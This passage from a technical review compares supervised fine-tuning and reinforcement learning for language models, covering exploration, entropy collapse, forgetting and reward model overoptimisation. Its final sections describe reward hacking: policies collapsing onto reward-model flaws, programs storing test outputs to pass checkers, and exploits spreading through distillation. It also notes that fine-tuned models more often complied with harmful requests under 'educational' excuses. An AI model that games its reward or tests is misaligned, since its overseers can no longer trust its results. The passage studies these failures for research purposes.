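### New solutions from practised parts

Shared parameters offer another way around the sampling problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 40% of the time, it succeeds about once in 10,000 tries. Training on shorter problems might raise the success rate for each step to 80%. The model would then solve the ten-step problem 11% of the time, and a group of 16 samples would usually contain a correct solution, even though training had never reinforced a full solution to that problem.

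*h1* (2025) tested a version of this by chaining school mathematics problems together and lengthening the chains during training. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the trained model did much better than its starting model even at $k=128$. Ordinary reward training on single problems did not have this effect. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that Qwen3-4B solved none of a family of synthetic programming puzzles in 128 tries, but solved them all after reward training in stages. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), in its review of such work, notes that models can learn problems they never solve at first if the reward credits partial progress.

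A model that has mastered each skill a task requires may not learn to combine them through reward training. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on synthetic tasks that require several skills in combination. Some models could perform every skill reliably but failed to improve because they never sampled a complete solution. SFT on a modest number of worked examples of the combination led to occasional successes, which reward training could then build on.

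Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the two sides test different kinds of tasks. On standard mathematics, where the base model can already solve most problems occasionally, reward training mainly makes those solutions reliable and loses some others. On tasks built from familiar parts, with difficulty or partial credit set so that the model succeeds early, reward training can reach solutions that the starting model did not find in 128 tries. The evidence comes mostly from open models with no more than about 32 billion parameters, so it does not establish a limit on what larger training runs can discover.

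### Entropy collapse

Exploration in the first sense tends to decline during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a large fall in the model's entropy to a very low level, with probability concentrated on a few tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains it as a feedback loop. Reinforcing successful answers concentrates the distribution, so the next samples are less varied and contain fewer new successes. The algorithm then reinforces a narrower set, which lowers entropy again.

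*Revisiting Entropy* identifies the variety of the training data, the reuse of answers sampled from earlier versions of the model, and the clipping threshold as three things that affect how fast this happens. Clipping, used in PPO and related methods, stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further push after reaching 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can go almost to 1. Because clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones, DAPO and ProRL use a higher limit for increases than for decreases.

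Another remedy is to skip updates on tokens the model already predicts with high probability. *UloRL* (2025) attributes entropy collapse to such tokens in correct answers, because training keeps pushing their probabilities closer to 1. With these tokens left out, entropy rose during training in all three models tested. Sampling at a higher temperature is simpler but less effective. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), it only delays the collapse. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) adds random noise to the model's parameters during training. This gave more varied solutions than GRPO and a higher pass@k when k was large, but the basic version did worse when k was small.

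A model can lose coverage even when its entropy stays high. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its output entropy matched the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still did better. ProRL's token entropy rose over training, yet the model's coverage lost more than three questions for each one it gained. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, adding a KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$ left pass@1 about the same but unexpectedly made pass@128 much lower.

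### A narrow starting point

Reward training can sample only solutions that its starting model can produce, and SFT may already have reduced their range. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on 30,000 reworded mathematics problems with solutions, for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The Gemma model's 100 solutions to each test problem became less varied in their final answers, sequences of calculations and wording, until most of the probability lay on a single solution.

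They show why this lowers pass@k even as average accuracy improves. If $\rho$ is the success rate on a problem, then across problems

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k]\le 1-\Big(\big(1-\mathbb{E}[\rho]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}$$

If a model solves each problem 60% of the time, its success rate has no variance across problems, and its pass@4 is 97.4%. A model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest has a higher average success rate, but the bound on its pass@4 falls to 91%, and its actual pass@4 is only 70%. A collapsed model resembles the second model because it repeats the same solution whether it is right or wrong.

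The same concentration leaves later reward training with fewer correct answers to learn from. For example, suppose only an unusual method can solve a problem, and the base model uses this method 5% of the time and carries it out correctly in one case out of five. The success rate is 1%, and 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a success. If SFT on the standard method cuts the unusual one to 0.05% of answers, the success rate falls to 0.01%, and only 0.16% of groups contain a success. Average accuracy may still have improved, because the standard method works on most other problems.

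Dang and colleagues observed this kind of slowdown when they continued with GRPO from the last SFT version, whose pass@1 improved slowly. An earlier, more varied version did better. The best starting point was a model that averaged the parameters of an early and a late version. It combined high pass@1 with high pass@k and reached better accuracy with less training data. They also proved that, for the simplified policy, reward training does not restore the variety among good answers that SFT removed, with or without a KL penalty. The loss of variety was milder in a larger test, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from 114,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and pass@k continued to rise, though more slowly after a while.

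Skipping SFT avoids the problem if the base model sometimes succeeds without it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reward training directly to models from partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. The RL-Zero models, which also skipped SFT, kept most of their variety. Where SFT is necessary, SED-SFT's results suggest that a model with more varied outputs can perform better after reward training, even if it scores slightly lower beforehand.

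SFT can also add solutions that reward training fails to find. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of problems in two ways, by SFT and with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved more questions than the SFT model at one try (40.8% against 36.0%). At 256 tries, however, the DAPO model solved 55.2%, the base model 63.2% and the SFT model 66.9%. SFT matched or exceeded the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks. Yue and colleagues found a similar advantage for a model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Whether SFT helps or hinders later exploration thus depends on whether its examples add methods the model lacked or repeat one it already favoured.

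### Learned scores in place of a checker

RLHF also learns from the policy's own samples, so it can't directly reinforce an answer that never appears. But its signal is less likely to disappear, because a reward model almost always gives sixteen failed answers different scores, while a checker gives them all the same one. If sixteen weak poems average −1.5 and the best scores −1.2, that poem has an advantage of 0.3, and the next group comes from a slightly better policy. Over many such steps, a model can move to texts that it would almost never have produced at the start. A reward model thus works like the partial credit that made unsolved problems learnable. The same steps can also lead to texts that score well because of flaws in the reward.

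A model that moves further during training does not necessarily end with a wider range of answers. A reward model also ranks acceptable answers against one another, and in Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GRPO with a reward model raised the win rate but cut the number of distinct answers by more than half. The losses researchers measure with checkers could therefore be larger under RLHF, but we can't estimate how much larger from pass@k results on mathematics.

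Kirk and colleagues offer more direct evidence. The best of 16 summaries from the SFT model beat the RLHF model's summaries on average, much as base models catch up in mathematics when given many tries. But these are averages over many posts, so for some posts RLHF may still have produced good summaries that the SFT model would never have written.

Measuring this prompt by prompt is hard because open-ended tasks have no agreed test of success. If the reward model is used as the test, a bad answer is more likely to pass when $k$ is large. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026) studies exploration in writing, instruction following and medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to score answers against written criteria. These rewards are closer to human preferences than a mathematics checker is, but they still come from a model applying a fixed list of criteria. To test RLHF itself, human raters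 would have to compare, for each prompt, the best of several hundred answers from the SFT model with the best of as many from the RLHF model.

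## Performance on unfamiliar tasks after copying and after reward training

Variety is how many different answers a model gives to one prompt, while competence on unfamiliar tasks is how many kinds of prompt it can answer well, so a model can have one without the other. For example, in a card game where the player must combine four cards to make 24, the prompt might state what a jack is worth. One model might always write the same formula for a given hand but read the jack's value from the prompt. Another might write several formulas for each hand but always count the jack as 10, as it did in training. If the jack's value changes, the first model can still answer correctly, but the second will get hands with a jack wrong.

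Kirk and colleagues' RLHF model could therefore write less varied summaries than the SFT model and still do better on unfamiliar news articles. But variety and performance on unfamiliar tasks are partly linked, because a model that has lost an unusual method will fail on problems that need it. Falling pass@k scores indicate such failures.

### Goldberg's three arguments

Goldberg (2023) asked why developers should use reinforcement learning when demonstrations are much easier to learn from. His note, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gives three arguments for using it. He credits the most important to a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and lead author of the paper that introduced PPO. Goldberg uses "reinforcement learning" to mean any method in which a model writes its own answers and something outside the model scores them.

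The most intuitive argument against supervised fine-tuning is that it penalises a correct answer for being worded differently from the demonstration. Goldberg doubted that this matters much, because the method works well in practice. The penalty largely cancels out when many writers answer related prompts, and reward training doesn't preserve alternative wordings either. But Goldberg also noted that a demonstration may train the model towards a phrasing that is hard for it to learn when it can already produce an equally good one. Later experiments on forgetting support that point.

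Demonstrations also show only correct answers. In learning theory, a careless teacher who picks all the examples can leave a learner with a wrong rule by omitting the cases that would expose it. A learner who can propose answers and be told when they are wrong is harder to mislead, but only if the training prompts include a case where the wrong rule fails. If jacks are worth 10 in every training prompt, a model that always counts them as 10 is never corrected for it.

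Schulman's argument concerns questions of fact. If a model knows the answer to a training question, copying the answer teaches it to use what it knows. If it doesn't, copying teaches it either to memorise the fact or, worse, to answer confidently without knowledge. Developers can't easily avoid questions the model can't answer, because nobody has a list of what it knows. The same problem affects a model trained to copy a stronger one, which learns to assert facts that only the stronger model knew and to decline questions it could have answered itself.

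Whether reward training fixes this depends on the reward. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

At $c=3$, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. At $c=0$, which is how a simple right-or-wrong checker scores answers, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Goldberg recommended a strong penalty for wrong answers but warned that it is hard to get right. A model may also never say "I don't know" unless SFT has first trained it to, or it may start saying so too often.

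According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers was better but did not effectively measure how much better, and human labellers sometimes lacked the information to check a claim. Schulman's argument is therefore a good objection to copying correct answers without regard to what the model knows, but a weaker case for RLHF as OpenAI then practised it. A developer could also sample a model several times on each question and write "I don't know" as the demonstration for questions the model usually gets wrong. This would still be SFT, but it requires the model's own answers and a way to check them.

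### A change of rules

The best-known experiment in favour of reward training is by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They first used SFT to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to answer in the required format, then continued with either more SFT or PPO with verifiable rewards, using equal computation for each.

In the card game, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in the training prompts and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. In the other task, the model followed street directions in New York. It learned to turn with commands such as "north" and "east" and then had to use "left" and "slightly right". Each task had a text version and a version with images. The table gives the percentage of hands solved, or of single navigation steps correct, under the new rules.

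| Task | Starting model | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

PPO also helped when only the pictures changed. Training on black cards with PPO raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while training with SFT lowered it to 13.7%. In a small test of 18 routes in cities around the world, success rose from 3 routes (16.7%) to 14 (77.8%) with PPO and fell to 2 (11.1%) with SFT.

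In the card game, more than half of the gap between PPO and SFT under the new rules came from SFT making the model worse. PPO's gain was about 3 points, and it depended on letting the model try again after feedback from the checker. The gain was 0.5 points with one try and 6.0 with ten. In navigation with images, models trained with either method completed at most 1% of whole routes under the new commands.

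PPO's advantage in the card game more plausibly arose because the starting model had some ability to read the rule from the prompt, which PPO left intact and SFT weakened. Negative feedback can't explain the advantage, because PPO's training prompts also counted every face card as 10, so a model that ignored the stated rule would have earned full reward. PPO could not restore the ability once SFT had gone too far. It also failed without any SFT, because the checker could not score the original model's rambling replies.

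Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and the checker's replies. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself, not its data. But all of these transcripts used the same rule, so the experiment did not test the kind of variety the model needed.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They repeated the card experiment with two other models and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes across a grid. SFT again failed when the instructions changed. To find out why, they put a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded on 68% of hands, close to its 71% in ordinary play. It could still play the game but had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never varied in training.

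To remedy this, they varied that part. In Sokoban, they replaced the four movement commands in each example with random words and explained what the words meant. Success with unfamiliar commands rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they tried demonstrations that included worked reasoning. The table gives the percentage of hands Llama solved. GRPO used a verifiable reward and started from a brief round of SFT.

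| Training | Training rule | Face cards worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Reasoning, one rule | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| GRPO | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Training on varied rules solved the problem only when the arithmetic stayed familiar. It raised success only to 6% when card values changed to 11, 12 and 13, the change Chu and colleagues had tested, and worked reasoning accounted for most of the improvement. GRPO still performed better on five-card hands.

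This disproves the claim that SFT can only memorise, but it does not show that developers can skip reward training. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. GRPO was a weak baseline in Sokoban, where the Llama version solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles, compared with 99% after SFT with reasoning. Lin and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report partly by its test results. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that handle images, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT data.

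### Longer training and better solutions

Short training runs can also make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model had improved in mathematics but had gained little or got worse in several other areas. With more passes, many of these scores recovered and rose above the base model's. The table compares results after eight passes through four versions of the data. The versions in the first three rows below the base model contain the same questions.

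| Training data | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning and solution | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Solution only | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short human-written solutions | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning about a number puzzle | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Copying the human-written solutions, which were of mixed quality and often skipped steps, made the model worse in all three areas. The best results came from a single teacher model. Data that would keep a model's answers varied therefore do not always carry over best to new subjects.

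Repeating examples may involve the same conflict. With the number of updates fixed, Ren and colleagues found that training on 2,500 examples eight times gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for training on 20,000 examples once. Training repeatedly on the same answers also makes a model favour them over acceptable alternatives, although the study did not measure variety.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data gained little or got worse. The trained models complied with harmful requests more often. After training on long reasoning, 67.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses to such requests contained excuses like "for educational purposes", compared with 6.3% for the base model. The model's score on HaluEval, a test of truthfulness, rose from 54.7% to 72.8%. This increase doesn't refute Schulman's argument, because the demonstrations were solutions to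 mathematics problems rather than facts the model might not have learned.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

SFT may fail on new rules because it erodes an existing ability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reward training erodes existing abilities less. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. They ran dozens of versions with different settings to compare models with equal accuracy on the new task. As SFT improved accuracy on the new task, it clearly lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks, while GRPO hardly changed them.

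The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

The most detailed experiment on the KL measure used a small network that learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an even image. A single curve based on the KL measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods, while measures of how much the network's parameters had changed explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL measure explained 71%.

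Suppose the network sees a 4 and answers "4" 50% of the time, "6" 29%, "0" 1%, and an odd digit 20%. If it trains on its own correct answers, which are the even digits, it can reach 62.5% for "4", 36.25% for "6", 1.25% for "0", and no odd digits. The reverse KL from the starting model is then $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. A labeller who marks every even image "0" is also correct, but matching those labels requires a KL of $\log 100$, or 4.6. Goldberg describes the same situation in a remark about needlessly hard phrasings.

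Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reward training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy nearest the starting model, provided that each update fits the correct samples almost perfectly. That policy would keep all the starting model's variety among correct answers. Sinha and colleagues showed that real gradient steps also favour frequent answers. In practice, a model can therefore stay close enough to the starting model to avoid forgetting and still lose variety.

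Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends less on the algorithm than on the answers used for training. In the digit task, SFT on labels drawn from the nearest correct distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a reward-trained model caused about as much forgetting as the reward training had.

### The model's own samples

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own samples and makes wrong answers less likely. Either difference could explain its advantage, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested them separately on the chemistry questions. Training the model to copy only the correct answers from its current samples protected its other abilities about as well as GRPO. Training with SimPO on right and wrong answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

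Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using larger models and verifiable rewards. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on either instruction following or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Each loss is the average drop in points on other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simple algorithm that learns only from correct answers when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

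| Training | Gain, instructions | Loss elsewhere | Gain, Countdown | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 25.2 | 27.8 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The comparison partly supports Goldberg's point about negative feedback. Learning from mistakes probably helped GRPO master Countdown, although GRPO also rescales its rewards. Most of the forgetting could be prevented without learning from mistakes. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

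The samples have to be reasonably fresh. When Chen and colleagues sampled correct answers once from the starting model and used them for SFT, the model still forgot a great deal. When they drew new samples before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned the new task about as well as with ordinary SFT, or better. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found a similar difference when training models to reason more briefly. Fresh samples shortened the answers without reducing accuracy, while fixed data shortened them less and made them worse. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) instead makes outside demonstrations more like the model's own output, then applies ordinary SFT.

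These results seem to conflict with the usual account of KL, in which SFT's forward KL preserves every peak of a distribution and reverse KL lets peaks disappear. Chen and colleagues explored this in a simulation. When the model had a single peak to cover both old and new tasks, SFT forgot slightly less. When it had two, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the old-task peak almost unchanged, while forward KL drew probability away from the old-task peak. They argue that a language model is more like the model with two peaks. They also found that KL from the starting model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments, so the benefit of fresh samples is better established than Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation of it.

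### What the reward adds

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared SFT and GRPO with equal amounts of data. Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using eight answers to each mathematics problem and a verifiable reward, raised its average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse on those tests. Part of that gap may come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, GRPO scored 45.7%, while SFT on a stronger model's answers scored 1.1%. The SFT score is far below chance, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise many answers. That test alone accounts for 3.7 points of difference in the average.

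The gap almost closed when SFT used as many correct answers as GRPO, about 39,000. It disappeared when Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 answers with wrong results and trained the model to copy them as if they were right. They suggest that these wrong answers contain useful intermediate steps. Larger data sets also included more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often in other subjects. The best mixture outperformed GRPO, with 90% of its answers from the reward-trained model and 10% from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B.

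SFT on that mixture uses no reward directly, but most of its data come from a model that reward training had already improved. The experiment therefore shows that a model can gain the benefits of reward training by copying, but not that the reward was unnecessary. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, which supplied the useful behaviour, beat GRPO on five reasoning tests with the same number of updates, though not the same total computation.

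Almost all of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, and the explanation based on distance may not apply to RLHF. With a checker, many policies tie for the best score, and training can settle on one close to the starting model. Reward model scores rarely tie, so without a KL penalty the single best policy may be far from the starting model. Training on fresh samples would slow the move towards that policy, but the KL penalty could matter much more in RLHF than it did in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, where it made little difference.

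## Reward hacking, exploration and loss of variety

A model that narrows under an accurate reward repeats good answers. If the reward is flawed, training can narrow the model to answers that score well only because of the flaw. Asking again will probably get a better answer from a model that gives a bad one 5% of the time, but not from a model that has collapsed onto the bad answer.

### Wedding parties and a misspelt template

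*Mysteries of mode collapse* relays an early case, recalled by Paul Christiano, in which OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Whatever opening the model received, its story led to a wedding party. The plot usually got there by a plausible route, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. The account is second-hand and covers only prompts from a fiction data set, and the reward was a sentiment score rather than a measure of human preferences.

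Christiano attributed the weddings to a weak sentiment model that was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding therefore scored highest however the story began. A reward model that scores how well an answer meets a request gives its highest score to different answers for different requests. Flaws in such a model can therefore ruin per-input diversity and still leave some variety across inputs.

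The other case comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who used PPO to train summarisers against an early reward model with a range of KL penalties. The most heavily optimised summariser used a single template for its summaries of Reddit posts. It described a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as someone who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, "negatively effecting long term fitness progress". Summaries about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent also contained "negatively effecting" and ended in "pls halp". They still mentioned the fridge and the rent, so they would have scored as varied on a measure of topics.

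This policy had a KL of 250 from its starting point. Its summaries were, on a geometric average, $e^{250}$, or more than $10^{108}$, times as likely under it as under the starting model. Labellers preferred the summaries of lightly optimised policies to those of the starting model. With more optimisation, they preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose. Selecting summaries by ROUGE, an automatic count of words shared with a reference summary, failed in the same way after less optimisation.

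### Quality that rises and then falls

Tracing this curve precisely would take many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies using either PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

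With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient, determines how fast the proxy's flaws cancel it. Both values differ between the two methods. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL under best-of-n and about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

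The KL of best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, quality peaks at a KL of 4, which takes about 148 samples per answer. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples per answer, so that point is hard to reach with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any rise in the proxy score is then real, so true quality keeps rising. For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors must grow as the policy moves away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving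 them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Stiennon and colleagues found a bias of this kind. When labellers edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more optimisation before quality fell. A larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL, so a better starting model gave no extra protection against a flawed reward. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

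In their tests, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result could depend heavily on training settings. Their set-up leaves out raters' errors, such as typicality bias, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

### How far the preference data reach

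*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curve to DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well as the formula. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithmic term. Correcting the objective for length did not remove the decline.

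Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ can raise the average reward by at most

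$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound has two parts because either resource can run out. A policy that stays within $K$ can select only so strongly among answers, and the data contain information about at most $2M$ of them. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. A hundred times as many comparisons justify about 4.6 more units of KL.

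They tested how peak gains depend on the amount of data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ itself. Growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root fitted far worse. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted fixed samples, without training a policy. The theorem also describes only the limit on gains, not the decline after the peak, because its proof uses the best possible estimate of each answer's reward, and optimising such an estimate never lowers true reward on average.

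### The same search finds improvements and flaws

A model cannot learn a better answer or an exploit from its own samples until it produces one. Suppose a reference model writes a brilliant, unusual story once in 10,000 tries and, equally often, a worthless one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Both score 2 points more than its ordinary stories. Drawing more samples or raising the temperature makes training more likely to encounter each.

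A KL penalty cannot separate the brilliant story from the worthless one at any coefficient, because the closed-form optimum depends only on an answer's reward and its probability under the reference model. Each kind of story rises to about 0.5% of the output with a coefficient of 0.5, and to about half with a coefficient of 0.1.

The penalty does help when the flaw is text that the reference model would almost never write. It could easily have kept "thoghtwise" out of the summaries. It helps less with padding, flattery and happy endings. People write these often, so the reference model gives them substantial probability, and a policy can move a long way towards them before the penalty becomes large.

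Developers can use fresh human judgements to distinguish between the two explanations. They can also collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, or about $1.4\beta d$ for four rounds. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The extra rounds would not reduce the loss from independent noise.

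### When a KL penalty fails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true quality plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They show that whether a small enough KL guarantees a good outcome depends on how common extreme errors are.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Enormous errors are rare, but much more common than in a bell curve. A policy can then gain a lot of reward with very little KL by making such an error slightly more likely. The table compares a heavy tail, where an error above $x$ has probability $1/x^3$, with a light tail, where it has probability $e^{-x}$. In each row, the policy raises the average reward by about 10.

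| Error exploited | How often the policy exploits it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL shrinks towards zero as the policy shifts towards rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the model it started from.

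These policies are only one of many families with high rewards, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

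If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This theorem seems to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also tend to make answers worse. The misspelt summaries are consistent with this. Light-tailed errors therefore do not guarantee that quality will keep rising as the penalty weakens, and the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

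A reward with fixed limits cannot have a heavy tail, so a checker that gives 0 or 1 avoids this failure. But the checker can still be wrong. A program that stores the tests' expected outputs gets a 1, and a policy can collapse onto programs like that.

### Copying answers that a score selected

Supervised fine-tuning does not optimise a reward, so it does not train a model to exploit flaws in one. A model trained on human demonstrations copies the writers' mistakes about as often as they make them. However, in Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Part of this advantage came from longer summaries, since controlling for length lowered the preference rates of the models trained on human feedback by about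 5 percentage points.

The protection weakens when raters or a reward model choose the examples, as OpenAI's labellers did for text-davinci-002. A model that perfectly copied best-of-$n$ answers would match the quality of best-of-$n$ sampling, including its eventual decline as $n$ grows. A single round can do only limited damage, because choosing the best of $n$ makes any answer at most $n$ times as common, but the effect compounds over repeated rounds. The table shows how an exploit spreads if it always gets the highest score and starts at one answer in 10,000. In each round, a new model perfectly copies the best of 16 answers from the previous model.

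| Rounds | Share of answers with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 99.9% |

Four rounds are equivalent to taking the best of 65,536 answers, slightly more than the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried. The training at each step is ordinary SFT, but the process as a whole maximises the reward. Similarly, if a model has already learned to exploit its reward, a student trained on its demonstrations learns the exploit too, even though the student's own training never uses that reward.

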